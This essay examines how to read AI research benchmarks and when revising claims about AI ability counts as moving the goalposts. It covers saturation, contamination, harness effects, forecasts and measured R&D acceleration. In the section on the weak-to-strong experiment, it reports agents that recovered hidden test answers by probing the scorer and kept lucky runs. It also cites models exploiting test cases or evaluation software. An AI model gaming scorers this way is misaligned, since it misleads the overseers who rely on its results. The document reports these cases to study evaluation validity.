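Some benchmarks are poor proxies from the start because their tasks leave out the hard part of the job. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, concludes that most benchmarks in the field reward finishing a task or answering correctly in one turn, and only a minority check whether the research is sound or reproducible. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) notes that benchmarks usually omit things like ambiguous goals, long time spans and coordination across projects. Scores may then show that AI is getting closer to automating research without showing how much is left. Even one research task can involve several abilities. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?*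 (2026) notes that showing an AI can find a known error in a paper takes different evidence from showing it can write a review that helps the paper's author. Anyone can spot such omissions in the task description when the benchmark comes out, so a skeptic who mentions them only after a model has passed has little excuse.

A good proxy can also become a bad one once developers train for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, found versions of this problem across 373 studies of AI evaluation and safety. The crudest version is contamination, in which the test questions end up in the training data. Branford and Kraft describe a subtler version, in which developers are suspected of choosing training examples that closely resemble SWE-bench problems. A model trained this way could score well without having seen the actual problems and still do badly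 on other code.

It is easier to suspect that a model was trained to do well on a benchmark than to prove it. OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and then advertised its o3 model partly on its FrontierMath score in December 2024. OpenAI promised only verbally not to train on the problems. This gives outsiders a reason to want a second test, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI broke its promise. The best evidence would come from testing the model on new problems of the same kind and difficulty. If its score drops sharply, training aimed at the original set becomes a likely explanation.

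A saturated benchmark doesn't show whether a model has mastered the task or its developers have tuned it to the test. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measured saturation in 60 benchmarks. They divided the gap between the best score *s*₁ and the fifth-best *s*₅ by the gap's standard error to get *R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅)/SE. Their saturation index, exp(−*R*²), is close to 1 when the top five models are too close to tell apart. The index was at least 0.7 for 29 of the benchmarks, which they classed as highly saturated, including 14 for which it was at least 0.9.

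The count of 29 depends heavily on one convention. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error as if a benchmark with *n* questions had only √*n*. For a 400-question benchmark whose top five scores run from 90% down to 86%, this gives a high index of 0.86. Counting all 400 questions would give a low index of 0.05. When they tried counting every question, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order, but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same category. The index also treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so a benchmark on which every leading model scores about 30% can register as saturated.

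Akhtar and colleagues found that 54.5% of benchmarks over five years old were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those under two, though the trend was not statistically significant. They suggest that repeated exposure gives developers time to optimize for a test. Keeping the questions secret made no visible difference to saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had secret questions, which is too few to rule out a benefit.

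Other scores mislead because the questions are faulty. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 SWE-bench problems that software developers had screened for fairness. OpenAI audited it and announced in February 2026 that it had lost its value as a measure of coding ability, as The Decoder reported. The auditors examined the 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set) had tests that reject correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

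The two faults distort scores in opposite directions. Tests that reject correct solutions make models look worse than they are, so Akhtar and colleagues cite SWE-bench Verified as a plateau that may reflect the test more than the models. Exposure to the benchmark in training makes models look better than they are. A skeptic who wants to discount a high score can cite this exposure but not the faulty tests, unless models passed those tests by remembering the official fix. The auditors also concentrated on the failures, so the audit provides little evidence about the problems that models usually solved. Still, faults like these take work to find, and a skeptic who learns of them after the result has good reason to revise an earlier opinion of the test.

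#### One model, two scores

A score can also depend on the harness. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, in which the player has to discover the rules by acting. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, tested GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model that OpenAI released in September 2026, in two harnesses. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% in the Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories so that the model can reuse its earlier work.

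The choice of harness affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points above the 62.7% it scored at maximum effort in the Standard harness. Many news reports, including one of TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness. When both models use that harness, the comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still an eightfold improvement.

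Sol's score had also depended on the same settings. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard got past the first level. Sol completed all six levels once the harness retained the model's reasoning and condensed its history.

Which of Astra's scores matters depends on the claim being tested. Comparing two models requires using the same harness for both. To find out whether AI could do a job, it makes more sense to use the best harness an employer could run, since no laboratory would remove an agent's memory just to make a comparison fair. Under either harness, the scores refute the claim that AI systems can't work out the rules of an unfamiliar game, but they don't refute the claim that AI systems don't improve lastingly from one job to the next, because both harnesses carry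 information forward only within a game.

Scoring rules can go wrong even when everyone uses the same harness. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a METR report on leading models that exploited visible test cases or the evaluation software instead of completing the task. They caution that such cases don't show how often models do this. Still, a critic who relies on an automatic score should check by hand at least some of the attempts scored as successful.

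### From fixed metrics to open-ended research

The most important validity question for AI research automation is whether success on a fixed metric carries over to research that has none. Some of the strongest evidence of success on a fixed metric comes from Anthropic's experiment on weak supervision, which Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. A small language model labeled examples, sometimes wrongly, and agents had to train a larger model from those labels. Their score was the share of a gap that they closed. The agents closed 97% of it, a score of 0.97, while two human researchers closed 23%.

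Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel for five days, a total of 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000. The two researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, so the agents had far more working time and were also free to invent methods. The comparison shows that agents can make fast and cheap progress on this kind of problem, but it is a poor estimate of how they compare with researchers who have the same hours and freedom.

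The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked and see the score each time. Some tried many random starting points and kept whichever happened to score best. Others recovered the hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks. They concede that unlimited submissions turned their test set into something closer to a practice set, and they recommend testing the agents' methods on entirely new data.

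Wen and colleagues did this themselves, with mixed results. They took two methods from the original task, judging chat responses, and tried them on mathematics and coding. The best method, which had scored 0.97 on the original task, worked on both, while the other worked on mathematics but failed on coding. They then tried a method that had scored 0.78 on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which is within the noise, but this doesn't show that the 0.97 method would have failed too. Wen and colleagues suspect that they drew too weak a signal from the larger model. They also observe that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models the agents worked with. A researcher who wants methods that work elsewhere would have to notice this, but the score gave the agents no reason to do so.

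Open-ended work has no such score, so someone has to judge it. Some developers have submitted AI-written papers to conferences, where reviewers don't know who wrote them. One of three papers by Sakana's AI Scientist-v2 met the acceptance threshold at a 2025 workshop, and a paper by another system, Zochi, was accepted at a major conference. Acceptance is weak evidence, though. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, twice had two committees review the same papers, and they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the successes.

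Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tried another approach, which they call shadow evaluation. They took two papers submitted to NeurIPS, gave the central question of each to an AI agent, and had original authors grade the result. The papers were not yet public, so the agent could not have memorized the findings or looked them up. One question was whether researchers can break a language model's "persona" into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights. The other called for a detector that warns when a model for tabular data has become less accurate on new data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model usage, and separate computing power for experiments.

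The graders rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done nearly all of the engineering, including hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Both graders found the agents' initial ideas reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

The agents' problems began when those ideas ran into difficulty. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, mostly based on small or artificial datasets. It then argued that no such detector could exist, which one grader, Viet Nguyen, called "a huge leap". AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same weaknesses as the human graders, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both agents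 stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector task with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness to check whether their setup was to blame. Sol found a real dataset, whereas Opus had relied mainly on artificial ones, but it also ran experiments too small to support its conclusions and made no new contribution.

Two questions are a small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written the papers. They may also have preferred the approach they had taken themselves. No researchers new to the topic got the same six days, so nobody knows how many people would have passed. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They released the reviews and the agents' records for others to check, as far as the unpublished paper allowed. Anthropic had restricted its strongest model's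 abilities in AI research, so the team could not test it, and the experiments predate Astra.

Even so, the two results are compatible. Opus 4.8 is newer than the model in Anthropic's experiment, so a weaker model can't explain the worse result. The most obvious difference is that Anthropic's agents received a score after every attempt and could see whether they were getting closer, while the agents in the shadow evaluations had to decide for themselves what evidence would answer the question and when to start over. Consistent with this, Wen and colleagues conclude from their own success that the bottleneck in their field is moving from running experiments to designing metrics that agents can safely optimize.

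This supports skeptics who say that scores on well-defined tasks overstate how much of research AI can do, but it doesn't show which ability is missing. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't agree whether the agents lacked creativity or judgment, or had become stuck in their first conclusions. They also acknowledge that laboratories might speed up AI development a great deal without automating open-ended projects like these.

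### Naming the fault before the result

Every test has some fault, so whether a fault excuses a skeptic's earlier claim depends on what the skeptic had said about the test. Let *p* be the probability that a system with the ability passes and *q* the probability that a system without it passes. A pass multiplies the odds that the system has the ability by *p*/*q*, and a failure multiplies them by (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*).

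If a test has *p* = 0.95 and *q* = 0.6, a pass multiplies the odds that AI has the ability by only 1.6, while a failure divides them by eight. A skeptic can therefore consistently treat failure as strong evidence that AI lacks the ability and success as weak evidence that AI has it, but only if they thought *q* was high all along. A skeptic who said that no model could pass without the ability was claiming that *q* is close to zero, and on that view a pass is almost conclusive. To raise *q* afterwards, they need new information, such as proof that the answers had leaked.

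The remedy is for skeptics to write down the fault they expect in a benchmark, along with a better test, before they see the result. A skeptic of SWE-bench might write, "A high score won't persuade me, because the agent is given the problem in a bug report. I would be persuaded if an agent spent a month choosing which bugs to fix in a large project, and the maintainers agreed with most of its choices." Likewise, people who expect AI to pass, and would cite a high score as evidence of research ability, should say in advance how much a low score would change their minds.

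Kirgis and colleagues did something similar when they collected predictions from twelve collaborators before sharing any results. The median collaborator gave a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance, and most expected it to fail for lack of creativity and judgment, which is what the graders later found. But nine of the eleven who answered a question about how the agents would fail expected them to get stuck in a loop of errors they could not fix, which did not happen. Without the written record, people who correctly predicted the rejection could easily have forgotten their mistake about the engineering.

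ARC Prize's tests show how to replace a benchmark openly. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, published the first version in 2019. It consists of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of colored grids and applies it to a new grid. OpenAI's o3 was the first general-purpose model to do well on it, in December 2024. Chollet publicly called this an important advance, but he also said that o3 still failed some very easy puzzles and predicted that it would probably score below 30% on the next version, which was not yet out. ARC-AGI-2 appeared in March 2025, and the version of o3 that OpenAI later released scored below 10% on it.

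ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with games in March 2026, when the best models scored at most 0.5%. ARC Prize still publishes results for the earlier versions, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains how to read results from all three. Models have now reached about 98% on the first. When Astra did well on the third, ARC Prize published both of its scores and reported that it had used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize called the model "a meaningful step change in frontier-model performance".

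A critic could still object that ARC Prize builds each version to be hard for current models, which guarantees a supply of tests that AI fails. That is true, so a low score on a new version is no evidence that progress has stopped. But Chollet has said that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. If ARC Prize tries to build a fourth version and can't find such tasks, his own standard will count against any further claim that the models lack general intelligence.

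## Telling a justified revision from a retreat

Sometimes AI passes a benchmark that a skeptic had called a good one, and the skeptic, who can't blame the test, makes a different claim. Scientists often change their minds after failed predictions, so the change doesn't prove bad faith. But someone who revises a claim after every failure can avoid ever being proved wrong. Telling a justified revision from a retreat requires looking at what the new claim adds to the old one.

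### Progressive and degenerating revisions

Imre Lakatos observed that scientists rarely abandon a theory over one failed prediction. In a 1970 essay, he described them as protecting a core of beliefs and adjusting the assumptions around it when a prediction fails. He thought this was reasonable as long as the adjustments were progressive, meaning that they predicted something new and at least some of the new predictions came true. He called a revision degenerating if it only accounted for the failure.

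In *Summits and Goalposts*, the blogger gus1365199, who teaches a graduate seminar, applies the distinction to AI and illustrates it with examples from astronomy. Astronomers who put the Earth at the center of the universe kept adding epicycles, small extra circles in each planet's path, which fitted the data they already had but predicted no new phenomena. When Uranus strayed from the path Newton's theory predicted, astronomers proposed an unseen planet and calculated where it had to be. In 1846 Johann Galle pointed a telescope there and found Neptune.

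Urbain Le Verrier, who had made one of the calculations for Neptune, later tried the same method on Mercury, whose orbit also differed slightly from predictions. In 1859 he proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan. Astronomers searched for decades without finding it, and in 1915 Einstein explained the orbit with a new theory of gravity. Le Verrier's revision was honest, because it gave astronomers a place to look, but it was wrong. A skeptic can likewise revise a claim in good faith and still be mistaken about AI.

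If an AI system without continual learning passes a research benchmark that a skeptic said would require it, the skeptic might say only that the benchmark must not have required it. This revision is ad hoc, meaning that it saves the theory but predicts nothing new. Or the skeptic might say that the tasks were too short for the lack of continual learning to matter, and predict that on month-long projects the same model will repeat in the fourth week the mistakes it made in the first. Anyone who can fund a month-long trial can test this prediction.

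In gus1365199's view, ARC Prize's series of benchmarks is progressive because each version specifies in advance the next abilities that models seem to lack. For ARC-AGI-3, these were exploration, modelling, goal-setting and planning. Lakatos also required predictions, and a new test that current models fail doesn't provide one until somebody says how future models will do on it. François Chollet did this when he correctly forecast that o3 would score low on ARC-AGI-2.

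Lakatos set no deadline for abandoning a degenerating program. He thought a scientist could reasonably stay with one in the hope that it would recover, provided they admitted its poor record. His friend Paul Feyerabend objected that a standard without a time limit rules nothing out. The objection applies to both skeptics and optimists, since either can always ask for a few more years.

### Four questions about a changed claim

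Lakatos was judging theories, but a goalpost-moving charge is about a person, so it requires a little more evidence. Answering four questions provides most of that evidence. Did the person concede that the earlier prediction failed? Did the earlier claim already imply the new test? Does the revised claim predict anything new? Did the person become less confident?

A skeptic who concedes has to name the prediction that failed, as Hofstadter did when he admitted that he used to think chess required thought. Saying "AI has come a long way" doesn't count. But conceding is easy, and a skeptic can admit every mistake without learning from any of them.

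A critic can check whether the old claim implied the new test by looking for the new criterion in what the skeptic wrote before the result. If a skeptic wrote in 2022 that AI couldn't do research because it couldn't choose problems, then a test of choosing problems is the original goalpost, even if AI has since done well on many coding benchmarks.

Failing to find it doesn't prove dishonesty, because people often don't notice that a criterion matters until something meets all the others. In a seminar on AI companions, gus1365199 asked whether a text-only relationship with an AI would count as friendship, given that some people have text-only friendships with other people. A student replied that online friends assume they would meet if one of them traveled near the other. The student hadn't realized this was important until they considered AI companions, which can't meet anyone. A skeptic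 can similarly discover that research involves more than they had thought, but they should then acknowledge that their earlier account of it was incomplete.

A new prediction helps only if the other side expects something different. "AI will still make mistakes next year" is new, but no optimist would deny it. The prediction also has to concern something that hasn't happened yet, or at least something the skeptic didn't know about when making it.

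The less likely a skeptic said a result was, the more their confidence should fall when it happens. A skeptic who gave AI a 5% chance of passing a test should lose more confidence after it passes than one who gave it 50%.

The charge is strongest when the skeptic concedes nothing, the new criterion appears nowhere in the skeptic's earlier writing, the revised claim makes no predictions, and the skeptic is as sure as before. Most real cases meet only some of these conditions. In one such case, a prominent writer admits to having moved the goalposts and defends doing so.

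### Patel's defense

On December 2, 2025, Dwarkesh Patel wrote that if someone had shown him Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of knowledge work. He argued that AI had since gained general understanding, few-shot learning (picking up a task from a handful of examples) and reasoning, abilities that people once thought sufficient for AGI. Yet AI companies weren't making the trillions of dollars they would make if their models could do most office jobs. He concluded that his earlier definition of AGI had been too narrow and that there was "more to intelligence and labor" than he had realized.

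The logic is sound, because if the abilities had been sufficient, they would have led to automation within a reasonable time. Patel also answers two of the four questions well. He admits a specific mistake, and his old claim implied the test he now uses, because he had expected the models to do the work. He has changed his list of what automation requires, but he still asks whether AI is doing people's jobs.

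Patel's argument shows that the old list of abilities was incomplete, but not which abilities it lacked. Any skeptic could use the same argument to add an ability of their choosing, so Patel needs separate arguments for adding continual learning.

It also depends on treating low revenue as a sign of low ability. The usual alternative explanation is that firms adopt new technology slowly, which Patel calls "cope". He points out that firms hire people all the time, and that a model as capable as a person would be easier to take on, since it could read a company's files in minutes and an employer could copy a model already known to be good. This is a fair argument about a model that can do a whole job, but it is weaker for one that can do half, because the firm would first have to reorganize the work around the other half.

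Two findings cited by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggest caution about judging AI's abilities by its economic effects. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. Patel could read this as evidence of missing abilities, and his opponents as evidence of slow adoption. Other economists estimated that people get much more value from chatbots than AI companies collect in revenue, so revenue may understate what the models can do. Revenue is an even poorer guide to the automation of AI research, because a laboratory could automate much of its own research without selling that ability to anyone.

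#### What Patel expects in 2030

Patel expects to keep naming missing abilities. He predicts that by 2030 labs will have made significant progress on continual learning and models will be earning hundreds of billions of dollars. He imagines himself saying then that this still isn't AGI: "We also need X, Y, and Z thing to get to trillions in revenue."

Announcing a retreat four years ahead is unusually candid, but it also protects his view. If AI gains continual learning and AGI doesn't follow, he has already said that something else would be missing, without saying what. Nobody can test a claim about X, Y and Z until he names them. His forecast that some knowledge work will remain unautomated in 2030, however, could be proved wrong.

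Patel's critics look at the same history and expect AI to gain the next ability too. That is compatible with Patel's expectation that the next one won't bring AGI either.

Patel's revenue figures are easier to check. In December 2025 he put the revenue of AI laboratories four orders of magnitude below the tens of trillions of dollars that knowledge workers earn each year, which implies revenue between $1 billion and $10 billion. Wiblin's figure for Anthropic alone in May 2026 was an annualized $47 billion. Either revenue grew very fast in those five months or Patel's estimate was already too low, and probably both are true.

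Cunningham and colleagues cite revenue growth of about threefold a year at AI companies, with exceptions such as Anthropic. If Anthropic grew only that fast from May 2026, its annualized revenue would pass $100 billion early in 2027, $200 billion that autumn, and $1 trillion early in 2029. Companies seldom keep up such growth for three years, so the 2029 date is a weak forecast. But it shows that Patel risks being wrong, since trillions in revenue before 2030 would contradict him.

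If revenue reaches hundreds of billions well before 2030, he will have predicted the right amount but too late a date. That would count against his remark that models become more useful only at the rate people with long timelines predict. If revenue grew that much without progress on continual learning, it would count against more than his timing, because he expected the two to arrive together.

### How far confidence should fall

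An invented example shows how much a skeptic should concede after a run of failed forecasts. A skeptic and an optimist forecast whether AI will pass four research benchmarks within a year. The skeptic gives each a 20% chance and the optimist gives each 70%. AI passes all four.

The optimist gave a pass on each benchmark a probability of 0.7, and the skeptic gave it 0.2, so one pass favors the optimist's view by 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 to 1. If the four results are independent, the ratios multiply, and four passes favor the optimist's view by 3.5⁴, or about 150 to 1. If the benchmarks are always passed or failed together, the last three passes add no evidence, and the ratio stays at 3.5 to 1.

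Real benchmarks lie between these extremes, and even a little dependence makes a large difference. Suppose both forecasters thought there was a 10% chance that one breakthrough would decide all four results, and a 90% chance that the results would be independent. The skeptic would then give four passes a probability of 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.2⁴, or about 2.1%. The optimist would give them 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.7⁴, or about 28.6%. The ratio drops from 150 to about 13. Models' rankings on different capability benchmarks agree closely, so a critic who counts each benchmark that models have passed as a separate refutation is probably overcounting, as is a skeptic who counts four low scores as four separate signs of weakness.

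Both forecasters had also estimated the probability that people would still be choosing nearly all the research problems at leading laboratories at the end of the year. The skeptic gave this 90% and the optimist 30%. It turned out to be true, which favors the skeptic by 3 to 1. The table shows how confidence changes for someone who began 95% sure that the skeptic was right, assuming that the last result is independent of the others.

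| | Benchmarks independent | Benchmarks move together |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence from the four passes | 150 to 1 for the optimist | 3.5 to 1 for the optimist |
| Confidence in the skeptic after them | 11% | 84% |
| All the evidence | 50 to 1 for the optimist | 1.2 to 1 for the optimist |
| Confidence in the skeptic at the end | 28% | 94% |

In the right-hand column, the skeptic's supporter starts the year 95% confident and ends it 94% confident. An outsider who saw only those two figures might think the supporter had ignored four failed predictions, when they had lost 11 points of confidence and regained 10. To judge whether confidence fell as it should have, one needs forecasts for each event that were made before it happened. If a skeptic picks an outcome afterwards and then claims to have expected it at 90%, that claim doesn't justify regaining any confidence.

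### How fast AI research is moving

The pace of AI research could settle part of the dispute if both sides had made numerical forecasts of it, as some forecasters have. In August 2025 METR published estimates of the chance that growth in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would triple by 2029. Cunningham and colleagues report a median estimate of 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters, who are people with outstanding forecasting records.

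Until late 2026, most evidence about the pace of research inside AI laboratories came from the laboratories themselves. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a document on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic concluded that the model did not cross its threshold for "dramatic AI-attributable acceleration" and was not close to substituting for its research scientists and engineers. Outsiders had reason to be wary of such judgments. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence because of its small sample and the way its questions were worded. METR added that the argument missed the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation.

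METR then examined Anthropic from the inside. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a confidence interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. If so, at the central estimate, AI alone made progress at least 1.5 times as fast. METR also saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

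METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the strongest evidence yet that AI speeds up AI research, but outsiders can't fully check it. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions freely, and it warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

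OpenAI's numbers show a smaller change. The company tracks its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. A Russian news report on its figures, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), puts progress since August 2025 at 16.4 points a year. Epoch AI's estimate for the period since late 2024 is 14 points a year. The difference is about 17%, far less than a doubling. Both findings can be true, because METR compared one company with its own past, and a company can speed up by catching up with its rivals. Skeptics who cite only OpenAI's figure are being selective, as are optimists who cite only METR's.

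#### Whether the acceleration could sustain itself

Faster research might just reflect more chips and more staff. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without any growth in those inputs. Their model is a loop in which more capable AI adds to research effort, research effort improves algorithms, and better algorithms make AI more capable. The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. In simplified form, progress accelerates by itself if

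(return to research effort) × (effect of capability on effort) × (effect of algorithms on capability) > 1.

They set the return to research effort at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both been growing about threefold a year. They put the effect of algorithms on capability at about 6.5, on a scale where one ECI point is one logarithmic unit. The remaining term, the increase in research productivity from each extra ECI point, then has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

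To see how close AI is, they compared Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 16 points lower. When Sonnet came out in February 2025, it wasn't clear that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic staff surveyed for a later system card put their speedup at fourfold. Spreading a fourfold gain over 16 points gives 4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09, or 9% per point, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely an overestimate, so the true average gain per point is probably lower.

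But an average can hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, the figure for those points would be 19%, above the threshold. With a twofold gain, it would be 9% again. Cunningham and colleagues say the effect has probably been increasing, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. In a note on the paper, two of its authors, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and say it is meant as a first draft.

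The paper also lists reasons why an acceleration might not last. Experiments may need more computing power than anyone can supply, and agents that optimize algorithms may soon run out of easy improvements. The loop could also improve the narrow skills that benchmarks measure much more than the broader ones that major discoveries require. Benchmark scores would then rise rapidly while the rest of research continued at its old speed, which is close to what many skeptics expect.

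These results don't refute every bottleneck claim. If METR is right, a skeptic who said AI couldn't speed up AI research much until it had research taste was wrong, but one who said AI couldn't take over the research without taste may still be right, since people remain in charge of it. A skeptic who used to make the stronger claim and now makes only the weaker one owes readers a concession.

### The same questions for optimists

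Optimists can move goalposts too, usually by making a target easier to hit. OpenAI's "automated research intern" is a good case to examine because the company set its own deadline and then announced that it had met it. In March 2026, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) described the goal as an "autonomous AI research intern" that could handle tasks taking a person a few days. In September, OpenAI defined the intern as a system that carries out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

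The revised wording kept the same task length but dropped "autonomous" and added "well-defined" and "under human direction". This isn't necessarily a retreat, since a human intern also works under direction on well-defined tasks. Sam Altman's original phrase, an intern-level research assistant, fits either version. Still, someone who heard "autonomous" in March might have expected more than a system that needed at least one intervention in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks it completed successfully.

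The definition also sets no success rate. OpenAI reported in November that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Success falls as tasks get longer, so the rate for work that takes days is probably below 35%. An employer might accept that rate from software that can try again overnight, but few would accept it from an intern. OpenAI cautioned that some of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers hand over.

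Some evidence supports the company. In an internal survey, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather have the latest internal model than a mid-career engineer equipped with a model from 2024 (Infobae, *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana*, 2026). The sample is small and the respondents were rating their own employer's product, but the nearly unanimous preference suggests that the system is at least as useful as an intern, even if it doesn't work like one.

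On the four questions, OpenAI does no better than many skeptics. It claimed success, so it had no failure to concede, and it judged that success by its own measurements against a definition that had become more modest. It also made no new prediction, since it set its other goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, in October 2025, the same month as the intern goal. OpenAI describes this researcher as able to work under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment. Some present systems arguably meet that description, so the deadline will mean little without a stricter description. OpenAI attached no probability to either goal, so nobody can tell whether its confidence changed.

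Anthropic's R&D Automation Index avoids some of these problems. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the company examined Slack messages and other internal records and rated the work on a scale developed by Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, the "leads" level, it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and none of the work reached AL5.

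An outside organization designed the scale, and Anthropic plans to publish the index regularly, so a stall or a decline would be visible. That makes it easier to hold the company to account than a single announcement does. The weak point is the word "leads", which ordinarily implies deciding what a research project is about. On this scale, Claude can lead a task that a person chose, described and supervised. A critic of the skeptics who quotes the 26% as evidence that Claude directs a quarter of Anthropic's research confuses the two meanings.

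The meaning of "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) can shift in a similar way. Whitfill and Cunningham found that some people use the term for any feedback from AI to better AI, some only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and some only for improvement that needs no people at all. By the loosest definition, RSI has already begun. Someone who forecasts RSI in the strictest sense, then claims to have been right because it has happened in the loosest sense, has moved the goalposts in their own favor.

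Jack Clark of Anthropic made a forecast in May 2026 that is harder to adjust afterwards. He gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be powerful enough to build its own successor autonomously. People will argue about whether a system is "powerful enough" if no laboratory lets one try. But the forecast has a date and a probability, so the outcome can count against him. If no such system exists by that date, the evidence will favor a skeptic who gave it a 5% chance by about 2.4 to 1, because the skeptic gave that outcome 95% and Clark gave it 40%. If one does exist, the evidence will favor Clark by 12 to 1.

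## First case: the claim that AI lacks research taste

Scientists talked about taste in research long before anyone asked whether a machine could have it. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) cites a 1986 talk by the mathematician Richard Hamming for the idea, and describes taste as judging which questions and experiments are worth pursuing before anyone knows how they will turn out. People who say AI lacks taste mean different things. Some mean that it can't choose a problem worth studying. Others mean that it can't choose good experiments once it has a problem, or that it misreads the results. An AI system could be good at one of these and bad at another, so each claim should be judged separately.

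### What people have meant by taste

Some researchers made the claim before "taste" was the usual word for it. Owen (2024), in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, asked eight AI researchers how AI might change their work over the next five years. One described a cycle that begins with "trying to figure out what I think the important problem is", continues with planning, and ends with "raw execution work". The abilities they said AI would have to improve before it could automate their jobs included open-ended planning and novelty, along with reliability and deeper reasoning. In the full report, *Automation of AI R&D*, the researchers judged engineering easier to automate than coming up with ideas.

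Owen also showed them some engineering tests then in development, such as debugging a codebase, and asked what it would mean if AI could pass them. Six thought that such an AI would take over a large share of their working hours. Two disagreed because their work depends on harder, more open-ended tasks. They predicted that AI able to pass only these tests would do little to automate research. So in August 2024, before AI had passed the tests, these two had already made the skeptics' usual reply about benchmarks.

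By December 2025 the missing ability was called "research taste". In *TastyBench*, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) defined it as the "intuitions and good judgment" behind a researcher's decisions, including the ability to choose good projects. They showed models summaries of two papers at a time and had them predict which would collect citations faster. The models did badly, and the researchers concluded that they lack superhuman taste. This conclusion is weak because an AI system would need only ordinary human taste to replace an ordinary researcher. Mahajan and colleagues also suspect that citations are a poor proxy for a project's value.

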